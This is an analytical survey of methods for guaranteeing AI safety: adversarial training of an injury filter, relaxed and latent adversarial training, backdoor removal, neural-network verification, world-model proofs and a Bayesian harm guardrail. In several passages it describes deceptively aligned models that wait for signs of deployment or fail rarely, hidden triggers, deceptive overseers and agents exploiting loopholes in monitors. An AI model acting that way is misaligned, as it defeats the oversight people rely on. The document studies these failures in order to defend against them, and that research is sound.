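To evaluate the filters, the team lowered the threshold to about 0.002, roughly the strictest setting at which human judges still liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. The final filter then rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but this mattered little because the writing model could generate another. In a random sample of about 100,000 passages, each version of the filter missed only two or three of the 2,447 that were injurious. The version with no adversarial training did as well as the others, so the low failure rate came mainly from the strict threshold.

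Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing", since the team had originally hoped for many more nines of reliability. He loosely matched the two measurements to two ways a system that only pretends to be aligned might fail. The first is to wait for a clear sign that training is over, which attackers try to imitate. The second is to misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably never catch it. Adversarial training had made some progress on the first measurement and none on the second.

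The team later wrote that its first announcement had been too positive. With the attack tool, one researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage describing a blatant injury that the filter scored at 0.001, below even the strict threshold. The contractors had mostly produced borderline cases, because they had been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. The filter was also too small to learn much from these cases. At an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, it still classed more than 99 percent of the held-out passages from the third round as harmless.

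These results are good evidence that adversarial training does not easily produce high reliability, but weaker evidence about what a better-run project could achieve. The task was also a poor model of malign failure, because the filter failed from incompetence, whenever it did not understand that someone had been hurt. The team concluded that future tasks should involve catastrophes that only a competent model can cause, since a model that understands a catastrophic action well enough to take it should also be able to learn not to take it.

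### If each failure is twice as hard to find

Christiano objected in 2018 that if the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, failures that training missed will occur once the system is in use. The objection would apply even if retraining removed every failure that an attacker found. At that rate, an attacker who searches for a year finds 24 failures, and a thousand attackers find 34. If a million copies of the system then spend a year in use, and each meets new situations as fast as one attacker can try them, 10 more failures will appear.

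The doubling is only an illustration. It assumes that developers remove failures one at a time, but fixing one failure may fix others. Redwood's experiment partly supports this, because each later filter resisted attacks that had beaten the earlier ones, including attacks it had not trained on. Most attacks that beat the final filter also beat the earlier filters, which suggests that retraining left old weaknesses in place and created few new ones. But training on about 19,000 passages only doubled the time needed to find a failure, so fixing some failures fixed others only to a limited extent.

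Christiano's main reply was that developers could make the attacker's task easier. They could give the attacker tools for understanding the model's internal workings, or AI assistance that makes it more capable than the model. They could count an attack as successful if it makes the model reason in a way that would be dangerous in some other situation, even if the model's output is harmless. They could also simplify the model's inputs. An attacker can imitate the server assistant's inputs more convincingly if they are short, standardised summaries instead of raw log files. Christiano recognised that training might also converge slowly or never, but he thought this less likely to be fatal.

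One reader accepted that an attacker with enough extra information might find every failure, but doubted that developers could ever know it had. This seems the more serious difficulty for a guarantee, because although a model could be safe after such training, developers would still need an argument that the search had missed nothing.

### Describing a situation instead of constructing it

An attacker cannot construct every dangerous input. For example, the server assistant might destroy a company's records if it were given the factors of RSA-2048, which the attacker cannot compute. In relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Evan Hubinger developed in 2019, the attacker only has to describe the situation, in what is called a pseudo-input. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is easy to write, and an overseer can then ask what the assistant would do.

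Christiano set two conditions for the descriptions. It should still be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if a model behaves unacceptably on any, the attacker should easily find such a description. The first condition excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because a model would fail on that description whenever the overseer could imagine such inputs.

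In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger weights each description by how likely it is to apply in use. If α is a description and A(M, x) = 0 means that model M behaves unacceptably on input x, the risk in use is approximately

Pr[A(M, x) = 0] ≈ max over α of Pr[α(x)] × Pr[A(M, x) = 0 given α(x)].

If one input in a billion contains the factors and the assistant always destroys the records when it reads those factors, multiplying the two probabilities gives this description a risk of one in a billion. A far-fetched description receives little weight because inputs are very unlikely to match it. Training then penalises the model by the largest such risk across the descriptions.

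Each product is the probability that the description applies and the model misbehaves, so it can't exceed the true risk. The largest product equals the true risk only if a single description covers essentially all the misbehaviour. Suppose a model has a thousand triggers, each appearing in one in a million inputs, and no input contains more than one. The true risk is one in a thousand, but if the search only considers descriptions of single triggers, the largest product is one in a million. The description "any input" avoids this error, but then the overseer has to estimate the original risk directly. A useful description therefore has to cover many failures while still being specific enough for the overseer to judge.

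Judging it is hard because the overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can construct. It has to work out from the model's internal structure what the model would do. Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of the model itself, which should have all the information about triggers that the model has. For the penalty to support a guarantee, the overseer must also not underestimate the risk. For every model that is too risky, there must be a description that leads the overseer to recognize this, and the attacker must be able to find that description. Developers must also be able to find a model that the overseer can confidently approve.

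An overseer built from a deceptive model may be deceptive too. Hubinger suggests that developers could use an earlier version that they still trust, and check often enough that the model cannot learn to deceive its overseer between checks. A commenter worried that training against the overseer's judgement might produce a model that only looks acceptable, making its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger replied that the judgement only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, so the danger is the more ordinary one of overfitting to the training signal. This holds only if the overseer catches the change early. Relaxed adversarial training removes the need to construct the dangerous input, but it requires a much better understanding of neural networks.

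### Attacking the network's internal state

Latent adversarial training also avoids constructing the input. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. The attacker changes these numbers directly. If f is the part of the network before the attack and g is the part after it, the objective becomes

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with every δᵢ no larger than b.

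In the RSA-2048 example, some pattern of activations must signal to the rest of the network that the factors are present. An attacker might produce that pattern without knowing the factors, and training could then remove the behaviour that follows from it. Casper and colleagues point out that some activation patterns do not correspond to any real input, so the attacker can also cause failures that could never happen in use. Christiano had foreseen that the limit on the attacker, b, would be hard to set. The attacker should be able to produce any failure that could occur naturally, but an attacker with too much control can make any model fail. If b is too small, the attacker may be unable to produce the dangerous pattern, and no proof shows which value of b is large enough.

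Casper and colleagues tested the method partly on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They planted eight in an image classifier and then trained it further without showing it the triggers. On a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and robustness, latent training produced a 68 percent larger improvement than input-based adversarial training, both against unfamiliar attacks and against backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image. Its advantage was only 1.5 percent for backdoors triggered by natural features, and about 1 percent on a text classifier trained on Redwood's injury data. These comparisons are somewhat biased towards latent training, because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one that gave good results.

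Both kinds of training sometimes did harm. Most versions of the image classifier trained on small pixel changes became more vulnerable to other attacks. In some language model experiments, adversarial training without examples of the backdoor trigger made the model more likely to respond to that trigger.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, had the attacker push the model towards a particular harmful answer rather than in any direction away from a good one. On a language model with eight billion parameters, the highest success rate among six kinds of attack fell from 49 percent before training to 7 percent afterwards. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. On an earlier seven-billion-parameter model, the method matched or beat a leading form of adversarial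 training on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The team still found ways to get past the larger model's safeguards by hand.

Sheshadri and colleagues also removed backdoors more effectively, without knowing the triggers, and suggested that this solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that survives safety training. But their method needed a rough idea of the harmful response as a target for the attacker, and a developer who does not know what a hidden failure would look like cannot provide one. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that latent attacks can potentially activate hidden failures.

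### How robust current models are

These experiments used small models, so their failure rates do not apply to the most capable models. In 2023, the research organisation FAR.AI wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that all contemporary machine learning systems were vulnerable to adversarial attack, including game-playing systems with superhuman average performance. It said robustness might continue to lag behind average performance, though researchers disagree about whether greater capability will close the gap. A year later, Sheshadri and colleagues described the best language models as persistently vulnerable to new attacks.

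In 2025 and 2026, researchers were still working to forecast and limit failures, which would have little purpose if training had removed them all. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives forecasts, and Li and colleagues put a bound on new kinds of failure, but neither is a worst-case guarantee. A forecast based on ordinary conversations is also likely to understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because few ordinary users spend hours searching for a failure.

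## Proofs about the network's outputs

A proof can settle whether a failure exists when a search has found none. A trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so a claim about its outputs is a mathematical statement. Some researchers therefore hold that a guarantee should be a certificate that covers every input in a stated set. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking software, singles out neural network verification because this method determines whether any input in a stated set can change a network's output, and supports the answer with a certificate instead of a test score.

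A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. A computer program called a verifier looks for an input in the set whose output lacks the property. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. A typical set contains a photograph and every image whose brightness values each differ from the photograph's by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the set contains about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, too many to test individually.

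### Exact solvers

Many networks are built from units that add up weighted inputs and apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we fix which units have positive sums, the whole network becomes a linear function. Linear programming, a standard and efficient method for systems of linear inequalities, can then determine whether a bad input exists in that case. But n units give 2ⁿ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 units.

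*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of these cases. For each unit, the solver keeps one variable for the value before ReLU and another for the value after, and temporarily allows the two to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one by one, and only occasionally has to split a unit into its positive and negative cases. If every remaining possibility leads to a contradiction, no bad input exists.

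Katz and colleagues applied the solver to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, making it about ten times larger than any network earlier methods could verify. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Even so, solvers have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that the original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the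 other 47.

### Passing bounds through the network

A cheaper method calculates the range of values that each unit can take, layer by layer. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, both between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

This network computes the distance between a and b, so y is never more than 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. It bounds both a − b and b − a between −1 and 1. After ReLU, each term lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds on their sum, y, are 0 and 2. The claim that y is at most 1.5 is true, but this calculation cannot prove it because it ignores that a − b and b − a are never both positive.

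Bound propagation is therefore sound but incomplete, meaning that it never certifies a false claim but may fail to certify a true one (*Certified Mechanistic Edits*, 2026). Interval arithmetic takes only a few times as much computation as running the network, so the computation required grows in proportion to the network's size. However, the bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

A verifier can get tighter bounds by keeping track of how the quantities depend on each other. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) describes zonotopes, which write each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms between −1 and 1. In the example, a is ½ + ½e₁ and b is ½ + ½e₂. Then a − b is ½e₁ − ½e₂, and b − a is exactly its negative. The strongest current tools use a related method, which bounds each unit above and below by straight lines.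 If t stands for a − b, then for every t between −1 and 1,

ReLU(t) ≤ (1 + t)/2 and ReLU(−t) ≤ (1 − t)/2.

When we add the two bounds, t cancels and y is at most 1, which is the exact answer.

A verifier can also divide the inputs into smaller sets. If it handles a below ½ and a above ½ separately, interval arithmetic gives y at most 1.5 in both cases, which proves the claim. If it also halves the range of b, it gets four squares and the exact maximum of 1. Branch and bound keeps splitting in this way, dividing either the input ranges or the two cases of a ReLU unit, until it proves the claim for every piece or finds a counterexample. Halving the range of every input gives 32 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2³⁰⁷² pieces for a small colour photograph.

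Developers can instead train a network so that its bounds are tight. In principle this is always possible. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses theorems showing that networks that interval arithmetic can verify can closely approximate other networks, although constructing them probably takes exponential effort. In practice such training reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained on small photographs with the best current methods. A network trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps labels 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and a verifier can certify 66.0 percent. When the same design is trained to withstand eight steps, the figures fall to 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

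A system that lost this much accuracy would not be competitive in Christiano's sense. But these figures don't show whether avoiding catastrophe is easier than labelling every altered image correctly, as he hopes.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not look inside the network at all. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the leading answer with probability p, which is more than ½. Then no change to the input smaller than

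r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter which answer is the most probable. Here r is a Euclidean distance and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, r is about 0.58. The result holds because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud overlaps the old one so much that the probability of each answer cannot change by a lot.

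The method runs the network once per noisy copy, so it works on networks far too large for exact solvers. But sampling only estimates p, so the certificate holds at a stated level of confidence. By the 3/n rule, if 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the developer can certify a radius of about 4.0σ at 95 percent confidence. With a million copies, the radius grows only to about 4.5σ.

The certificate also covers only the area around one input, so the developer has to repeat the sampling for every new input. It applies to the majority answer, not to the original network. Adding more noise widens the radius but makes the input harder to recognise. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models, which process each piece of text with a few of their many subnetworks.

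### What verifiers could prove in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed in 2025 on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

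These are some of the winner's results, from Ladner and colleagues:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives a change of one brightness step | 123 | 0 | 77 |
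| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | Grid limits hold within a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is right in stated encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text filters | 4,000 | Rewording does not change the label | 418 | 662 | 0 |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. The problems set for it ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The number of parameters doesn't predict difficulty well. The vision transformers had about 2,000 times fewer parameters, but the winner still failed to settle more than a third of their problems, partly because the designers of those problems had removed the ones that a simple method could prove.

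Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are also harder to verify. They use softmax, which turns scores into proportions through exponentials and division. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* points out that linear arithmetic cannot represent these operations exactly. The competition's transformers were simplified to two or three layers and labelled only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to tighten the bounds for softmax.

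One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result calls for caution because these problems contain few if any false claims that would expose a faulty verifier, and the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers to other problems as incorrect. The winner had one such answer and another tool had 94. At present, "proved" usually means that a complicated program reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring separately checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. They also warn that many verifiers' proofs assume exact real numbers, while computers round them, and the difference can matter for inputs very close to the boundary of a property.

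For language models, the available results are weaker or concern smaller parts. *BlockCert* (2025) studies TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. It extracts a substitute for each block of the network and bounds the difference between the output of the substitute network, F̂(x), and that of the original, F(x):

‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ Lⱼ.

Here εᵢ is the error in block i, and Lⱼ is the largest factor by which block j can magnify a difference in its input. The product covers all the later blocks. If each block can double a difference, an error in the first of 22 blocks can grow by a factor of about two million. *BlockCert* measures the errors on recorded inputs and partly assumes the limits on magnification, and it explicitly does not claim a guarantee for all inputs.

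*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies claims about individual attention heads in two smaller language models, BERT-tiny and GPT-2. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that control which words in the text the model uses. For BERT-tiny, a uniform ball of changes around a sentence was too crude to distinguish two heads, but a set shaped by actual paraphrases could distinguish them. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) seeks formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers, which screen text for a language model. Such a classifier can be much smaller than the model it protects, so a proof may be feasible for the classifier alone.

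### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Verifiers usually work without information about the algorithm a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such information could shorten a proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to test them all, and the models were right on 99.92 percent of them on average.

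Gross and colleagues examined the weights to work out how the models do this. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number that gets the most attention. The team used this understanding in 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a lower bound on accuracy. For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the proof assumes the worst possible effect on accuracy.

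Running the model on every input takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that a model of this type must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. The simpler sequences have the same largest and last numbers as the original and at most one other number from it. Checking only these takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent. Proofs that used more of the explanation took about 2 million operations, but the best average bound among them was 70.2 percent.

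Shorter proofs therefore gave looser bounds. Part of the loss has the same cause as in the interval example. Suppose a proof requires the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying every combination of x, y and z would take too much computation. Minimising f and g separately may use a different value of y in each. The team reduced this error by moving the part of g that depends mainly on y into f. Without this step, the bound dropped from 70.2 percent to 34.9 percent.

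The tightness of the bound also depends on how accurately the explanation describes the model. Some of the proofs approximate the attention scores by a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models that fit this pattern better. Even where this relationship was clearest, though, fit accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation in tightness.

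The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable structure. When the team approximated several of the model's matrices separately, each error was small, but the team had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to be common in deeper networks. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, pursues this approach.

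Their theorem allows any formally defined score, so a formula for catastrophe could replace accuracy. But it bounds an average, and a guarantee of 95.3 percent still allows nearly 800,000 failures among the 16.8 million inputs. Developers who can tolerate a catastrophe on only one input in a billion would need a far tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and presents the method mainly as a way to grade explanations of a network. That use seems more achievable than a safety guarantee, because even a loose bound shows which of two explanations is better.

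### Giving the attacker more freedom

In 2018, Christiano described how verification relates to adversarial training. An attacker searches for an input on which the system behaves badly, and this search is exponentially hard. To prove that no such input exists, one could list every input and show that the system behaves well on each, but the list would be exponentially long. In optimisation terms, the attacker's search is the primal problem and the list is a solution to its dual.

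A proof system shortens the list by counting more things as attacks. In the interval example, the attacker can choose a − b and b − a separately, each anywhere between −1 and 1, instead of choosing a and b. It chooses 1 for both and reaches y = 2, although no real input produces these values. Taking the upper limit of each range gives the best attack in one step, so a one-line proof rules out any higher value of y. With straight-line bounds, the attacker must use the same t in both terms, but it can set each ReLU output anywhere up to the line above it. The best attack then gives y = 1, and the certificate is still short.

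A useful proof system has to allow enough imaginary attacks to make the certificate short, but not so many that safe systems can't be certified. Sum-of-squares proofs, which rely on the fact that a sum of squares is never negative, extend the attacks in another way. They let the attacker use a "pseudodistribution", which passes some of the tests for a probability distribution over inputs but need not be one. Latent adversarial training and Hubinger's pseudo-inputs also let the attacker go beyond real inputs, but they only search the larger set of attacks, without ruling out every attack in it as a proof does.

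Christiano thought that this picture might make a written specification unnecessary. Developers could start with an overseer who recognises catastrophes, extend the overseer's judgements to imaginary attacks, and train an attacker against those judgements. The result would be statistical rather than a certificate in the traditional sense. One reader objected that verification would need orders of magnitude more judgements than training does, and that the ratio would get worse in complex environments. Christiano again replied that an easy property might add little to the work a hard task requires. Nobody has shown which of them is right for a large model, but the objection is serious if each judgement takes a person's time.

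### From outputs to effects

All these proofs concern a formally defined set of inputs and a formally defined property of the outputs, and these can differ from what people care about. In the competition's text-filter problems, a separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers generated several rewordings of a sentence and asked for a proof about the smallest box that contains all their lists. A rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box. Many points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless.

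For the server assistant, a proof might establish that no input in a stated set leads to a command that deletes the backups. If the property covers only deletion, the assistant could still destroy the backups with a script that overwrites the files. A forged log may also lie outside the set, since it need not resemble anything the developers have seen. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks written by language models, warns that a network built to an outdated tax schedule will be certified as readily as one built to the current one. Outside the stated inputs, these certified networks fail without warning, so developers have to supply a guard that checks each input.

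Even a correct specification of a network's outputs covers only part of what determines the outcome. Good advice from an ACAS Xu network may not keep two aircraft apart if the sensors are wrong or the other aircraft turns unexpectedly. One set of competition problems includes a small drone's motion in the proof to show that its controller is stable. Another neural network, trained to approximate the real physics, represents that motion, so the proof applies to the real drone only as far as the approximation holds.

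## Proofs about a system inside a model of the world

Whether the company keeps its records depends on what the server assistant's commands do to its disks and backups. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs about these effects. It defines guaranteed safe AI as any design in which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative bound on harm. The specification states which effects in the world model are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, and outsiders can audit this certificate.

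For the server assistant, the world model might describe which machines hold which files, how often disks fail and how staff respond to alarms. The specification might require the chance of losing every copy of the records within a year to stay below one in a million. The verifier would examine each plan the assistant proposes, and the company would carry out only plans that come with a proof. No one needs to understand how the assistant works. The program that finds the proofs can also be untrusted, because a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a proof.

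The definition adds two conditions. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err towards overestimating danger.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that other industries became safe through models as well as tests. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports modelling in general, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, could search for conditions that its designers left out of the model.

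### Levels for each component

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
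| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logical formula in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automated attacks using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
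| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same coverage, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Such a bound, with a proof short enough for people to check |

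Strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its users. But a high level in one component does not make up for a low level in another. If a Level 10 proof uses a Level 1 world model, people can read the proof, but it is about a simulator that nobody understands.

Most specifications about outcomes can't be proved at level 5. This world model looks ideal because it assumes nothing, but that means it includes possible worlds where the company loses its records whatever the assistant does. A proof at this level has to be about the assistant's own behaviour, so it has the same limits as proofs about outputs.

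Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For systems that deal with the economy or with human users, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the modeling, either by writing models as readable programs or by learning a distribution over models from data.

### What the bound is worth in reality

Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most ε. Suppose also that the model's distribution over outcomes differs from the real one by at most δ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Harm is one such event, so

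real probability of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a thousand, the bound is 0.001001. A proof that harm is impossible in the model would lower it only to 0.001, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from the model. The true risk may be much smaller, but the proof does not show this.

One wrong assumption, such as treating the two backups that share a disk as if they were on separate disks, can cause an error of this size. If a disk has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a year, a world model with two independent disks gives a one in a million chance of losing both backups, but the real chance is one in a thousand.

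Small errors also accumulate. If the world model is wrong with probability at most η at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note that a policy proven safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − η)ⁿ.

With η at one in a million and 10,000 commands a day, this is 99 percent after one day but only 2.6 percent after a year. To keep it at 99 percent for a year, η would have to be about three in a billion.

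It is hard to show by observation that a model is this accurate. Suppose the model predicts a range of outcomes for each command, and the outcomes of three million independent commands all fall within their predicted ranges. By the 3/n rule, the developer can conclude that the model is wrong at most about once in a million commands, the error rate in the example above. But this conclusion holds only for commands like those observed. An assistant that searches for plans that look good in the model will tend to find plans for which the model is wrong, much as in Christiano's example of a powerful search that exploits a slightly inaccurate prediction.

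The best answer to the ε + δ problem is to make the model pessimistic, because only errors that understate danger weaken the guarantee. If the model never underestimates the probability of harm, the real risk is at most ε, however large δ is. A model that allows for both backups being on one disk would be safe in this sense. However, a verifier using a pessimistic model would reject many harmless plans, and developers would still need a reason to believe that the model is pessimistic about every hazard that matters.

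### Whether an adequate world model is possible

The most general objection is that the world is too complex or chaotic for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker where the model is unreliable. The bound would then better reflect what is known, but it might be too weak to be useful.

They also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world where this is possible can be modelled well enough. This seems less convincing, because an AI needs only one way to cause harm, while a guarantee has to rule out all of them. For example, an intruder can wipe a company's disks without being able to predict what the staff will do next.

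The third reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, even though an explicit assumption can still be false. A regulator can challenge a written assumption that two disks fail independently, but may never discover the same assumption inside a trained network.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing the ways people might behave, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A proof about the server assistant could then cover staff who answer an alarm in a minute, in a week or never. This works if the system can be made safe regardless of what people do. It is less promising for an AI that gives advice,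 because almost any advice can be harmful if people respond badly enough.

Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues say that these facts have to be inferred from data, with suitable caution about what remains unknown. They also propose narrower uses, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that the synthesiser cannot make any sequence on a fixed list would require little biology, but proving that it cannot make any dangerous sequence, including new ones, would require a model of how sequences cause disease.

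Proofs about software also assume that the hardware runs it correctly. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues point to a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to extend the proofs to sensors, memory and processors, with components that reveal tampering and erase their secret keys. This would prevent some attacks, but the proof about each component would still depend on a model of how it behaves physically.

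Monitoring can catch some of the remaining errors. Dalrymple and colleagues would compare observations with the world model while the system runs, and switch to a simpler, trusted fallback system if they disagree. They would also approve a system for a limited time, so that the proof covers fewer steps. Monitoring helps only if the disagreement shows up before the damage is irreversible. If the two backups are on one disk, for example, the monitor may not detect the mistake until both are lost.

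### Listening to every plausible theory

Instead of relying on one world model, a system can consider many and act only when all the plausible ones agree that an action is safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound on harm from this idea. They call each candidate model a theory, τ. A theory starts with a prior probability P(τ), and the data D change this to a posterior probability

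P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) P(D | τ),

so theories that predicted the data well gain probability at the expense of the others.

The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let S be the set of theories that it keeps, H the event of harm, x the proposed action with its context, and τ* the true theory. Then

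Pr[H | x, D, τ*] ≤ max over τ in S of Pr[H | x, D, τ].

The guardrail blocks the action if the right-hand side is above a chosen threshold. If α is less than βP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − β the inequality holds for every action at every time.

The proof depends on evidence being unlikely to count heavily against the true theory, τ*. When τ* generates the data, the expected value of 1/P(τ* | D) never rises, so the chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/β is at most β. This means that, with probability at least 1 − β, the posterior of τ* never falls below βP(τ*). In that case τ* is always in S, because βP(τ*) is greater than α and the posteriors add up to at most 1. The most pessimistic theory in S then predicts at least as much harm as τ* does.

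The bound can apply to an agent whose actions change what it sees, because it does not require independent data. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for independent data from a fixed distribution. This simpler bound holds after some finite but unspecified number of observations.

The central assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. This is weaker than the assumption it replaces, that one model is nearly right, but nobody can check it for a system that acts in the open world. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm and accurate posteriors. Bengio and colleagues plan to estimate the bound with neural networks, and they recognise that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimate.

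The drawback is that the guardrail blocks harmless actions. With 1,024 equally likely theories and β at 1 percent, α must be less than about one in 100,000, so a theory can block an action even after the evidence has made it very improbable. A realistic list of theories would be much longer. If the prior halves with each bit needed to describe a theory, and the true theory takes 100 bits, α must be below about 10⁻³². As in Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, each additional bit requires more caution.

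Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulation. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a hidden string of ten binary digits determined the average reward of each action. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the most rewarding actions were the most dangerous. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little, whereas with α near 1 it rejected few actions and the agent often died. The 1,024 possible strings were equally likely at the start, so the theorem offers no assurance unless α is below 1/1,024, which is towards the cautious end of this range.

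A guardrail that used the true theory did well at strict thresholds, but the agent often died when the threshold allowed a 10 percent risk for each action. If all 25 actions carried that risk, the agent would die in 93 percent of episodes.

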